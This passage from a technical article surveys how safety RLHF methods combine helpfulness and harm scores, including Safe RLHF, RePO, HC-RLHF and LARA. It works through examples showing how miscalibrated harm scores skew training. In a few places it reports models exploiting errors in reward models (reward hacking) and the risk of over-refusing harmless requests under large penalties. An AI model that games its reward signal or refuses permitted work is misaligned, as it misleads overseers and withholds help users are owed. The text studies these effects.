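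They instead normalise each reward separately before adding, which reduced the share of non-Chinese outputs to 5.6%. Adding a large penalty for output in the wrong language reduced it to about 1% even with ordinary GRPO, but a developer can write such a penalty only if they foresee the failure. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) measured the imbalance directly while training models on mathematics problems. When they added two rewards before normalising, one dominated the training updates by roughly a factor of ten.

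Ichihara and colleagues prove that separate normalisation makes the result independent of each score's unit and zero point. It doesn't undo compression, however. In the three-response example, it amounts to setting ν to the standard deviation of helpfulness divided by that of harm. With true severity, ν is 0.09 and the partial answer scores highest. With the learned scores, ν is 1.21, just below 1.25, where the choice switches, so the full answer scores highest.

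Normalising within each group can compress differences that the harm score captures. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out that in a group of two responses, total rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same training signal as total rewards of 0 and 2. They normalise each reward separately, which preserves the difference when the 2 comes from satisfying two separate rewards. This doesn't help with a single harm score, because a group with true severities of 0 and 1 would still get the same signal as a group with 0 and 50. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead normalises each reward over the whole training batch. When a batch contains many prompts, this keeps the larger gap fifty times as large as the smaller one.

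Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that giving every reward equal influence is a poor fit when some rewards matter more than others, as with safety and style. Each normalised reward can be given its own weight, but Liu and colleagues found that such weights can have little effect. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to solve mathematics problems correctly and keep its answers under 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short is much easier to learn than solving the problems. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a hard competition test by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. Both rewards were exact, so miscalibration can't explain this. If refusing is easier to learn than answering well, the weight on harm could be a similarly unreliable control.

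Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With separate normalisation, accuracy on the same test rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A rule like this needs a threshold for what counts as correct, which is obvious in mathematics. A similar rule for harm would again need an accurate zero point.

*SAW* (2026) changes the weights during training, on the grounds that a model learns some objectives sooner than others and that the rewards for those it has already learned then add mostly noise. It weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The weight on a learned harm score would therefore depend on where the score's zero point is set. The learned scores of −2, 1 and 2 have a coefficient of variation of 5.1. Adding 3 to each, which changes nothing in an ordinary weighted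 sum, reduces it to 0.51.

### Bending the scores before adding them

Because a weight can't change the relative spacing of the scores, some researchers transform the scores first. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a transformation from a definition of what training should achieve. Under their definition, training should multiply each response's old probability by P(good)^(1/β), where P(good) is the probability that the response is "good", and then rescale the results so that they total 1. Training with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the old probability by e^(score/β) before rescaling, so the two agree if the score is the logarithm of P(good).

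They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. For harmlessness, the reference could be a stock refusal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that preference is σ(r − r_ref), where r is the response's raw score and r_ref is the reference's. The score to train on is therefore

log σ(r − r_ref)

If a response must be both helpful and harmless, and people judge the two independently given the response, the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. This sum has no weight ν, so developers change the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness by choosing different references.

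After the transformation, improving an already good response barely raises its score. Suppose people prefer response A to the reference 99% of the time and response B 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of writing B rather than A by 10. Training on transformed scores multiplies them by 1.01.

It also favours responses that do well on both counts. Suppose response A beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, and response B beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum, so training on raw scores favours neither. The probability of being good on both counts is 0.81 for A and about 0.45 for B, so training on transformed scores multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.8.

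Wang and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using Anthropic's public data on which chatbot responses people found more helpful or more harmless. For comparison, they trained on weighted sums of the raw scores, trying nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reporting the best. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median response on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum did better at every level of drift from the starting model. Its advantage was largest at high drift, where models trained on raw scores had begun to exploit errors in those scores. In separate tests with one reward at a time, models trained on raw scores overused lists and stock advice to see a therapist or a lawyer, and the transformation reduced both.

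The test suits the method because it counts success on both qualities at once, which is what the transformation is meant to produce. It also treats a response just below the median for harmlessness the same as a catastrophic one. The larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may compress scores as they do.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, later tried the transformation on a single score for general quality. After a correction for length, the model trained on the raw score beat the starting model in only 0.1% of comparisons. The log-sigmoid transformation raised this to 47.6%, still slightly worse than the starting model. Their alternative, which uses σ(r − r_ref) without the logarithm, reached 70.8%. But that curve is flat at both ends, so it would compress severe harms even more.

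### Severe harms stay compressed

Wang and colleagues note that their transformation is roughly linear below the reference. Dangerous responses fall in that range when harmlessness is measured as the learned harm score with its sign reversed. In the three-response example, we can use the refusal as the reference for harmlessness and the full answer as the reference for helpfulness.

| Response | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Sum |
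|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | log σ(0) = −0.69 | log σ(−5) = −5.01 | −5.70 |
| Partial answer | log σ(−3) = −3.05 | log σ(−3) = −3.05 | −6.10 |
| Full answer | log σ(−4) = −4.02 | log σ(0) = −0.69 | −4.71 |

The full answer still scores highest and the partial answer lowest. The transformation narrows the harmlessness gap between them from 1 point to 0.97. With true severity in place of the learned scores, the sums would be −5.70, −4.36 and −50.69, and the partial answer would score highest.

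Other references can change the result. In some of their experiments, Wang and colleagues used the starting model's median score as the reference for both helpfulness and harm. If the partial answer is the median, the full answer wins narrowly, with −1.36 against −1.39. Lowering the helpfulness reference from 2 to 1 makes the partial answer win, with −1.01 against −1.33 for the full answer and −1.36 for the refusal. So the transformation can select a middle option that no weighted sum would, but whether it does depends on the choice of reference, and the same references would select the partial answer even if it were nearly as dangerous as the full one.

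In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) try to make training more sensitive to very bad scores. They argue that a response that is terrible in one respect can get the same plain sum of rewards as one that is slightly poor in all. Their transformation shrinks differences between rewards above a threshold and enlarges differences below it. In the version that worked best, a harmlessness reward r above zero became ln(r + 1), and one below zero became 2r. An AI judge preferred the resulting model to one trained on a plain sum in 75% of harmlessness comparisons that weren't ties, and in 52% of helpfulness comparisons.

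Below the threshold this is again a straight line, so it doubles the penalty for harm without changing the relative spacing of severe harms. In the three-response example, the combined scores become 1.10 for the refusal, 0 for the partial answer and 1 for the full answer. The refusal scores highest, and with this threshold and curve, no other slope would put the partial answer first. The threshold of zero is also arbitrary for a Bradley–Terry score, and Wang and colleagues got worse results when they used zero as the reference for every prompt.

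The flattening contributed little. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed it and kept the doubled slope, harmlessness fell slightly and helpfulness rose slightly. They tuned the settings of their transformation but compared it with a plain sum that gave both rewards a weight of 1. A plain sum with a larger weight on harmlessness might have achieved some of the same improvement.

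## A limit on average harm enforced by a multiplier

With a fixed weight, developers decide how many points of helpfulness offset one point of harm. In Safe RLHF, they instead set a limit on the average harm score, and training adjusts the weight until the model stays within that limit. Developers then don't need to know the unit of the harm score, but its zero has to be in the right place, which doesn't matter with a fixed weight.

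### From every response to the average response

Dai and colleagues would ideally make the policy as helpful as possible while keeping the harm score of every response to every prompt at or below zero. This rule is stricter than the one they train on. In the three-response example, only the refusal passes. Compression would do no damage under this rule, because only the sign of a harm score matters.

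Reinforcement learning can't enforce such a rule directly. It works from samples of the policy's responses, and a language model gives every possible response at least a tiny probability, including responses that never turn up in a sample. Dai and colleagues therefore put the limit on an average:

maximise average helpfulness, subject to average harm score ≤ L

Both averages cover all the training prompts and all the responses the policy might generate, so a safe response to one prompt can offset an unsafe response to another. The limit L was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third.

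The standard way to handle a limit like this is to turn it into a charge. The Lagrangian is

average helpfulness − λ × (average harm score − L)

where λ (lambda), the Lagrange multiplier, can't be negative. Training adjusts the policy to raise this quantity and adjusts λ to lower it. When the average harm score is above the limit, the bracket is positive, so a larger λ lowers the total. When the average is below the limit, a smaller λ does. The two adjustments balance when the average is exactly at the limit, or when λ has fallen to zero because the most helpful policy is within the limit anyway.

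In practice the two adjustments alternate. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score each one. Training then makes a response more probable if it has a high value of

(helpfulness − λ × harm) / (1 + λ)

The top line is the familiar weighted sum, with λ in place of ν. Next comes the update of λ:

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × λ × (average harm score − L)

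The average is a moving average over recent responses, and α sets how fast λ adjusts (0.01 in the first round and 0.04 later). If λ is 1, α is 0.01 and the average is 2 points above the limit, the update raises λ to about 1.02. The logarithm keeps λ positive but also makes it slow to recover from low values. At λ = 0.1, the same excess would raise it by only 0.0002.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the same scheme for tasks with many steps, where harm accumulates and a second network predicts the remaining harm. Safe RLHF instead gives each response a single harm score when it is complete.

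### The multiplier as a price

The multiplier is the number of points of helpfulness that a response must add to offset one extra point of harm score.

In the three-response example with the limit at zero, a policy that gives the full answer with probability p and otherwise refuses has an average harm score of 2p − 2(1 − p), or 4p − 2. The limit therefore allows the full answer half the time, for an average helpfulness of 2.5. A policy that mixes partial answers with refusals could give the partial answer two-thirds of the time, but its helpfulness would average only 1.33. The best policy under this limit answers in full half the time and refuses the other half, with an average true severity of 25.

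Moving from refusal to the full answer adds 5 points of helpfulness and 4 points of harm score, so training favours neither when λ is 5/4, or 1.25. When λ is lower, training favours the full answer, the average harm score rises towards 2, and the update raises λ. When λ is higher, training favours refusal, the average falls towards −2, and the update lowers λ. The break-even value of λ is also the amount of helpfulness gained per point by which the limit is raised. Raising the limit from 0 to 0.4 allows the full answer 60% of the time and raises helpfulness from 2.5 to 3, which is 1.25 points per point of harm score.

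This back-and-forth can overshoot. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats oscillation as inherent in traditional methods of this type. A KL penalty makes the policy respond more gradually. If β = 1 and the starting model writes all three responses equally often, λ settles at about 1.27. The trained model then refuses 48% of the time, answers in part 8% and answers in full 44%.

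### Which errors the limit tolerates

Suppose a cost model has the wrong unit and the wrong zero, so that it gives a × harm + b instead of the correct harm score. Its average score is then a × average harm + b, so limiting that average to L has the same effect as limiting average harm to (L − b)/a.

If L and b are both zero, a doesn't affect the policy, so doubling every score halves the multiplier and changes nothing else. An error in the zero point can change the policy, because adding b to every score is equivalent to lowering the limit by b. The table shows the best policy in the three-response example with the limit at zero.

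| Harm scores | Full answers | Helpfulness | True severity | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As learned: −2, 1, 2 | 50% | 2.5 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Doubled: −4, 2, 4 | 50% | 2.5 | 25 | 0.625 |
| Raised by 0.5: −1.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 37.5% | 1.9 | 18.8 | 1.25 |
| Order of the answers reversed: −2, 2, 1 | 66.7% | 3.3 | 33.3 | 1.67 |

Adding 2 to every harm score would leave only refusals, and subtracting 2 would allow the full answer every time. The arbitrary offsets between prompts in Safe RLHF's harm score do less damage, because only their average matters and they partly cancel. If one prompt's scores are all 5 points too high and an equally common prompt's scores are all 5 points too low, every policy has the same average harm as before, so the best policy doesn't change.

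The unit matters again when the limit isn't zero, as in Safe RLHF's second and third rounds. If a retrained cost model gives scores twice as large, a limit of −3 is only as strict as −1.5 was before. In the three-response example, no policy can meet a limit of −3, because even always refusing averages −2. With doubled scores, a policy can meet it and still answer in full one time in eight. Dai and colleagues added their penalty on large scores in the same round that they lowered the limit to −3, and a penalty that shrinks the scores makes that limit stricter.

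Even with the limit at zero, Safe RLHF's recipe only approximately corrects for harm scores in the wrong unit. Because it divides by 1 + λ, halving λ from 1.25 to 0.625 to offset doubled harm scores makes the KL penalty about 28% weaker relative to the scores. The update rule for λ is unaffected because it multiplies λ by the excess harm, and that product stays the same when the excess harm doubles and λ halves.

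### Compression changes which harms the limit allows

Adjusting λ can't correct compression, because λ multiplies every point of harm score equally. At λ = 1.25, moving from the refusal to the partial answer adds 1 unit of true severity and 3.75 points of penalty, while moving from the partial answer to the full answer adds 49 units and only 1.25 points. Per unit of true severity, the penalty for the mild first step is 147 times the penalty for the dangerous second step.

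Now suppose training used the true severities. None is below zero, so a limit of zero would allow only refusals. With a limit of 0.5, the best policy gives the partial answer half the time and refuses otherwise. Its average helpfulness is 1 and the multiplier is 2. Under the same limit, a model that chose only between the full answer and refusal could give the full answer just 1% of the time, for an average helpfulness of 0.05.

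That policy is much less helpful than the one trained on learned scores, but a stricter limit explains only part of the difference. With the true severities and a looser limit, training could match the learned-score policy's helpfulness of 2.5 by giving the partial answer five times in six and the full answer one time in six. Average severity would then be 9.2 instead of 25.

The same thing happens between prompts. Suppose half of all requests are the risky one in the example and half are about swearing. On the swearing prompt, a refusal has a harm score of −2 and a severity of 0. A rude answer has a harm score of 1 and a severity of 1, and is 3 points more helpful than the refusal. The rude answer therefore adds 1 point of helpfulness per point of harm score, while the dangerous answer adds 1.25. With a limit of zero on the average learned harm score, the best policy always gives the dangerous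 answer and never the rude one. With a limit of 0.5 on true average severity, the best policy does the reverse.

A single multiplier pools risk in this way whatever the scores measure. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network* notes that a single global limit can't guarantee safety in any particular situation. Some methods therefore train a network to set a different multiplier for each situation, although this amplifies the oscillations. With a separate limit for each prompt, low harm on one could not offset high harm on another. But the scores' zero point would then have to be correct for every prompt, because errors on different prompts could no longer cancel out.

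### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues applied the method for three rounds, starting from Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of following instructions. In each round they collected new responses and judgments, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. They called the resulting models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, but only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Dai and colleagues also had people and GPT-4 compare the models' responses in pairs, and converted the results to Elo scores, a rating system used in chess. In the human comparisons, Beaver-v3 scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. In GPT-4's comparisons, the leads were 245 and 268 points. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 364 points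 means winning about 89% of comparisons, and a lead of 238 means about 80%.

Judging helpfulness and safety separately seems to have helped. Crowdworkers agreed with one another less often when they gave one overall ranking (61.65% of the time) than when they judged helpfulness (69.00%) or safety alone. Ordinary RLHF on the overall rankings made the model more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. Replacing the cost model with the output of a safety classifier also improved harmlessness much less, so the harm rankings apparently added useful information to the safe-or-unsafe labels.

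As intended, training used a smaller multiplier λ when the model met the limit, which kept training from focusing on harmlessness alone. By the third round, the model was safe enough that training mostly preserved its harmlessness while raising the helpfulness scores of its responses.

These results are strong evidence that the method makes harmful responses rarer. They don't show that it weighed severity correctly, because every harmful response counts the same. Harmful responses fell from about 531 to about 25 per 1,000. If the average severity was 1 for the original 531 and 50 for the remaining 25, total harm would have risen from 531 to 1,250. That outcome is unlikely, since Alpaca-7B surely gave some dangerous answers, but the count can't rule it out.

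In the three-response example, the policy trained on learned scores and the policy trained on true severities with a limit of 0.5 both give a harmful response half the time. Both would count as 50% harmful, although the first policy's average severity is 50 times the second's. Elo scores don't help, since they come from pairwise comparisons. To test the weighing of helpfulness against harm, evaluators would have to grade the severity of the remaining harmful responses.

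### How sensitive training is to the limit

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) includes an experiment that gives some idea of how much a small error in the zero point could matter. Its method keeps the limit on average harm but trains the policy directly on people's comparisons. This requires two trained models, where Safe RLHF requires three (a reward model, a cost model and the policy), so it uses less memory.

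In one version, they continued training a model made with λ fixed at 2, now using a released Safe RLHF cost model's harm scores to adjust λ. This multiplier rose while the average harm score was above the limit and fell when the score was below it. They tried four limits and scored the responses with a different Safe RLHF cost model.

| Limit | Average harm score | Average helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
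| 1.4 | −2.5 | −12.3 |
| 1.495 | 3.0 | −10.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | −4.3 |
| 1.6 | 5.6 | 1.7 |

Loosening the limit by 0.2 is equivalent to subtracting 0.2 from every harm score. If training had settled at each limit, the average harm score should have moved by about 0.2 on the cost model used in training, but it moved by 8.1 on the cost model used for testing. Differences between the two models could explain part of this gap. Training also lasted only 20 steps, so λ may still have been fluctuating.

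The absolute numbers are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Du and colleagues describe the adaptive version as better than the fixed one and chose a limit of 1.495. Yet a model trained with λ fixed at 3 scored −10.6 on harm and 0.1 on helpfulness on the same test data, which is better on both measures. The table is therefore a reason to check several limits, but a poor estimate of the size of the effect.

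Du and colleagues also propose a way to estimate average harm without a cost model. They have several people mark each response as safe or unsafe, convert the share who mark it unsafe to log-odds, and average the log-odds over responses. They prove that with enough data and iterations, their method comes arbitrarily close to the best policy within the limit. But the proof defines harm by the log-odds of people's judgments, so it doesn't account for compression that comes from those judgments.

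### A guarantee against sampling error

Safe RLHF estimates the average harm score from a limited number of responses, so the true average may exceed the limit even when the estimate doesn't. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. During training they enforce a deliberately pessimistic limit:

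average harm score + K × standard deviation of harm scores ≤ L

K depends on the number of samples and on how much confidence the developer wants. After training, the model has to pass a safety test on prompts not used in training. The test computes an upper bound on the average harm score, and if the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chance of returning a model whose average harm score is over the limit is no higher than a level the developer chooses, which was 10% in their experiments. The proof assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts and that the sample average is roughly normally distributed.

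In 30 trials with a small Qwen model and a limit of zero, HC-RLHF never returned a model over the limit. A method that failed 10% of the time would also have no failures in about 4% of such experiments, so the result supports the guarantee. With a Llama model and limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, each tried once, HC-RLHF met all five limits and Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. In a comparison of responses to 100 prompts, a GPT-4-class judge found HC-RLHF's Llama model more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It found HC-RLHF's model more harmless in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%. A stricter limit shouldn't make responses more helpful by itself, so other differences in training may explain part of the gain in helpfulness.

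The guarantee covers the average of the learned harm score, so an error in the score is also an error in the guarantee. Suppose a safety test scores 4,000 responses for harm, half at −2 and half at 2. The margin for sampling error at 90% confidence is about 0.04. If the score's zero point is off by 0.5, that error is about 12 times the margin, and the test can't detect it because the test uses the same scores.

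The zero point is also less certain in HC-RLHF than in Safe RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues left the safe-or-unsafe labels out of the cost model's loss because they argued that terms based on them artificially push the two groups apart. They trained the model only on comparisons, which leave the zero point arbitrary. A limit of zero therefore no longer corresponds to the border between safe and unsafe, although the paper still counts responses that score above zero as harmful.

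### Setting the price without retraining

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, July 2026) describes LARA, a version that leaves the language model unchanged and applies the multiplier λ when the model answers. In LARA's simplest form, the model writes 20 responses to a prompt, and a program picks the one with the highest value of helpfulness − λ × harm.

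To find λ, they collect 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts and estimate the average harm score for different values of λ. Increasing λ never raises this average, so they can find the right value by repeatedly halving the search range. They repeat the calculation on resampled data and use a value near the top of the resulting estimates, which again guards only against sampling error.

The table shows the multiplier they found for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters as they tightened the limit.

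| Limit | Multiplier | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4 | 0.6 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.7 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5 | none exists | – |

Tightening the limit from −4 to −4.5 has the same effect as adding 0.5 to every harm score, and it makes the multiplier 29 times as large. In the three-response example, this shift didn't change the multiplier, because there was only one way to trade helpfulness for a lower harm score. Over thousands of prompts, the reductions in harm score that sacrifice the least helpfulness run out first, so a tighter limit needs a larger multiplier. At a multiplier of 17.4, a difference of 0.1 in harm score outweighs 1.7 points of helpfulness, so an error that small can decide which response the user sees.

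Chittepu and colleagues set the limit at −4 for Llama, which already had a low average harm score, and at 0.8 for a Qwen model, which needed a more permissive limit. Choosing limits to suit the starting models is practical when the zero point of the harm score is arbitrary, but it means that the limit doesn't express a fixed standard of safety.

On 1,024 test prompts, picking the best of 20 responses with the calibrated multiplier balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF did best overall. The choice of multiplier had a clear effect when Safe RLHF's released reward and cost models graded the responses, but almost none when GPT-4o-mini did. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini barely distinguishing the two qualities, since its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with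 0.13 for the released models. Another possible explanation is that a higher multiplier improved the learned harm score more than it reduced harm, because the released models learned from human judgments similar to those used to train the models that picked the responses.

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) describes a method that doesn't use a multiplier. The method tracks how much of a fixed harm budget is left while the model writes a response. It assumes that no part of a response has a negative harm score, so safe text can't refill the budget. Safe RLHF's scores are negative for safe responses, so a developer would have to choose a new zero point before using them this way.

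## Limits on each response and on the whole distribution

Under a limit on average harm, a response with a harm score far below zero can offset one with a score above zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* calls this "safety compensation" and illustrates it with two prompts. A model's responses to them have harm scores of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero although half its responses are unsafe. The −10 may not reflect a real benefit, since two equally harmless refusals can get different scores.

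One remedy is to penalize each unsafe response and give no credit for very safe ones. Another is to compare the whole distribution of a model's harm scores with that of the model it started from.

### Charging for positive scores only

The first remedy is Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which replaces every negative harm score with zero before averaging:

maximise average helpfulness − λ × average of max(harm score, 0)

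The usual KL penalty also applies. In the two-prompt example, the average after this "rectification" is 2.5, and lowering the −10 to −20 wouldn't reduce it.

If λ can grow without limit, this objective is equivalent to the strict rule that no response may score above zero. If the policy can produce any response that breaks this rule, the rectified average is positive, and a large enough λ makes the penalty outweigh any amount of helpfulness. Otherwise, the penalty is zero for every λ. No real language model obeys the rule exactly, so training can only get closer to it.

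In each training step, the policy responds to a batch of prompts, the reward and cost models score the responses, and the algorithm splits them into safe and unsafe at a harm score of zero. Training then makes safe responses more or less probable according to their helpfulness alone. For unsafe responses, it uses (helpfulness − λ × harm)/(1 + λ), the same formula as Safe RLHF. Finally, λ rises by a small multiple of the batch's rectified average harm score.

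Unlike Safe RLHF's multiplier, λ never falls, because a rectified average can't be negative. The researchers therefore capped it, which kept the penalty finite, though still very large. When they trained Alpaca-7B, λ ranged from 1 to 15. They also scaled helpfulness down to a tenth, so one point of harm score on an unsafe response counted as much as 10 to 150 points of helpfulness. For Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model from Meta, the equivalent was 20 to 1,600 points.

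### RePO against Safe RLHF

To look for safety compensation directly, RePO's developers picked prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average harm score was already below zero, although nearly half its responses scored above zero. Safe RLHF improved little on these prompts, as expected, since its limit was already met. Near the end of training, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe, compared with only a few under RePO.

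They then compared the fully trained models. A released Safe RLHF cost model scored responses to Safe RLHF's test prompts. GPT-4o graded responses to 100 of those prompts and to about 400 from four other sets, which cover physical safety, hate speech, controversial topics and malicious instructions.

| Model | Average harm score | Scored zero or below | Safe per GPT-4o, 100 Safe RLHF prompts | Safe per GPT-4o, all five sets |
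|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | 43.99% | 48% | 23.74% |
| with Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 81% | 51.16% |
| with RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 94% | 72.03% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.51 | 41.59% | 37% | 21.98% |
| with Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 73% | 45.91% |
| with RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 86% | 68.60% |

In the Llama model trained with Safe RLHF, low harm scores on some responses offset high scores on others. The model's average score is almost 7 points below the limit, yet nearly a quarter of its responses score above zero.

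The cost model passes 76.74% of that model's responses and GPT-4o passes only 45.91%, but most of this gap comes from the prompts rather than from leniency in the cost model. On the 100 prompts from Safe RLHF's own test data, GPT-4o passes 73%. The other sets are harder, and some of their prompts are direct requests for bad advice, such as a reason to hold soda in your mouth for an hour to remove plaque. On the physical-safety prompts, GPT-4o judged only 24% of the Safe RLHF model's answers safe, and 49% of the RePO model's.

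RePO beat Safe RLHF in every column, so the method seems to work, but it is less clear that rectification is the reason. RePO's developers treat the comparison as a test of rectification alone, but on Llama they trained RePO with a learning rate 2.5 times as high as Safe RLHF's, and on Alpaca they compared it with a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had released. RePO also produced lower average harm scores, although its penalty does not reward scores below zero. Some of its advantage may therefore come from stronger training against harm in general, and a stricter limit on average harm for Safe RLHF might have closed part of the gap.

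The helpfulness scores do fit RePO's design, which gives the model no reason to make a safe response safer at the expense of helpfulness. They rose by 1.01 points on Alpaca and 0.16 on Llama with RePO, and fell by 0.71 and 1.20 with Safe RLHF. GPT-4o's preferences were less one-sided. When it compared the two Llama models on the 100 familiar prompts, with instructions to put harmlessness first, each won 42% of the time.

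None of the five prompt sets was designed to detect refusals of harmless requests, the failure one would expect from such a large penalty. Like those in Safe RLHF's own evaluation, the safe rates also don't measure how severe the remaining unsafe responses are.

### What rectification needs from the harm score

Compressing the scores does no damage under the strict rule, but the position of the zero point becomes critical. In the three-response example, the learned scores are −2 for a refusal, 1 for the partial answer and 2 for the full answer, so only refusals pass and average severity is 0. If every score were 1 point lower, the partial answer would score exactly zero and the best policy would always give it, raising average severity to 1. If every score were 2 points lower, the best policy would always answer in full, and average severity would be 50.

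This also shows that a limit on each response can select the partial answer, which no fixed weight on the learned scores could do. The limit only has to fall between the harm scores of the partial and full answers. Safe RLHF's limit of zero does not, because crowdworkers label both answers unsafe.

When errors in the zero point differ between prompts, they partly cancel out under an average limit but not under a limit on each response. The limit on each response rejects some harmless answers to prompts whose scores are all too high and lets harmful answers through on prompts whose scores are all too low.

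With a finite penalty, the spacing of the scores above zero matters too. The rectified scores in the example are 0, 1 and 2, so the combined scores are:

- refusal: 0
- partial answer: 2 − λ
- full answer: 5 − 2λ

The partial answer beats the refusal only if λ is below 2, and it beats the full answer only if λ is above 3. No λ meets both conditions, so the partial answer is never the best response. As λ rises, the best response switches from the full answer to the refusal at λ = 2.5.

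Rectification brings the partial answer closer to being favoured. Before rectification, the partial answer was 75% of the way from the refusal to the full answer in harm score and 40% of the way in helpfulness. Setting the refusal's negative harm score to zero reduces the 75% to 50%. For some penalty to favour the partial answer, the full answer's harm score would now need to be above 2.5, compared with above 5.5 for a fixed weight on the unrectified scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, about 82% of crowdworkers would rank the full answer as more harmful than the partial one at the 2.5 threshold, and about 99% would at 5.5.

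It can also correct a bad trade between prompts. In the earlier swearing prompt, a rude answer has a harm score of 1, a severity of 1 and 3 points more helpfulness than a refusal. The average limit ruled out this answer but allowed the dangerous full answer. With rectified scores, the dangerous answer adds 2.5 points of helpfulness per point of harm score and the rude one adds 3, so a λ between 2.5 and 3 rules out the dangerous answer and keeps the rude one. Any λ between 0.061 and 3 would do that with true severities, so compression makes the range much narrower.

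All this describes RePO's objective, which its algorithm only approximates. For an unsafe response, the algorithm measures helpfulness and harm relative to what two other networks predict for the prompt. If a model always gives the partial answer, those predictions are 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harm. A refusal is 2 points less helpful than predicted, and its lower harm score doesn't count in its favor, so training makes it less probable. The full answer is 3 points more helpful and 1 point more harmful than predicted, so training also makes it less probable if λ is above 3. If we ignore the KL penalty, this model would keep giving partial answers. A model that started out refusing would keep refusing at the same λ.

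### Rectifying the average instead

Pandit and colleagues use a similar-looking penalty in Certifiable Safe RLHF, but they average before they rectify:

maximise average helpfulness − λ × max(average harm score − d, 0)

Here d is the limit and λ stays fixed throughout training. In the two-prompt example with d = 0, RePO's penalty is 2.5λ, but this penalty is zero because the average is below the limit, so safety compensation remains possible. Their classifier's scores run only from 0 to 1, which restricts how much one response can offset. But with a limit of 0.5, a response that scores 0.01 can still offset one that scores 0.99, because their average is 0.5.

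They chose this deliberately. They think a limit on each response would make training brittle, because it would require controlling the worst of all possible responses. That is true of the strict rule. RePO's penalty avoids the problem by averaging the excesses, but loses the strict guarantee.

Their theorem bounds how far the average harm score can exceed the limit d. Let R_max be the largest absolute value a helpfulness score can take, and let ε be the excess the developer will accept. If λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy under the penalty is at least as helpful as the best policy within the limit, and its average harm score is at most d + ε.

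In the proof, the best policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so its total is its average helpfulness. A policy that exceeded the limit by more than ε would incur a penalty of more than λε, which is at least R_max, so its total would be below zero. It would therefore be worse than the best policy within the limit, as long as the latter's average helpfulness isn't negative. The theorem omits this condition. Without it, λ has to be at least 2R_max/ε.

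The required λ can be large. If helpfulness scores run from −5 to 5 and the developer accepts an excess of 0.01, λ must be at least 500, or 1,000 without the extra condition. Pandit and colleagues used a moderate fixed value instead and didn't calculate R_max. In one comparison, their classifier scored about half of the responses to jailbreak prompts as unsafe when λ varied between 3 and 10. With λ fixed at 30, it scored every response as safe, but helpfulness fell substantially.

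The bound is sufficient but often far from necessary. In the three-response example with the learned scores and a limit of zero, any λ above 1.25 keeps the average exactly at the limit. The best policy is then the same as with Safe RLHF's multiplier.

Human judges preferred the resulting model to Safe RLHF's on harmlessness in 677 of 1,172 comparisons and preferred Safe RLHF's in 455. Since Pandit and colleagues changed both the cost model and the penalty, we can't tell how much the penalty contributed.

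They do rectify each response separately when the model is in use. The model writes ten candidate answers, and a program picks the one that maximizes helpfulness − λ × max(harm score − d, 0). The average of rectified scores is never smaller than the rectified average, so this penalty is stricter. If at least one candidate is within the limit, a version of the theorem applies to the chosen answer itself. With ten candidates, over 90% of the answers were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF.

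### How often and by how much

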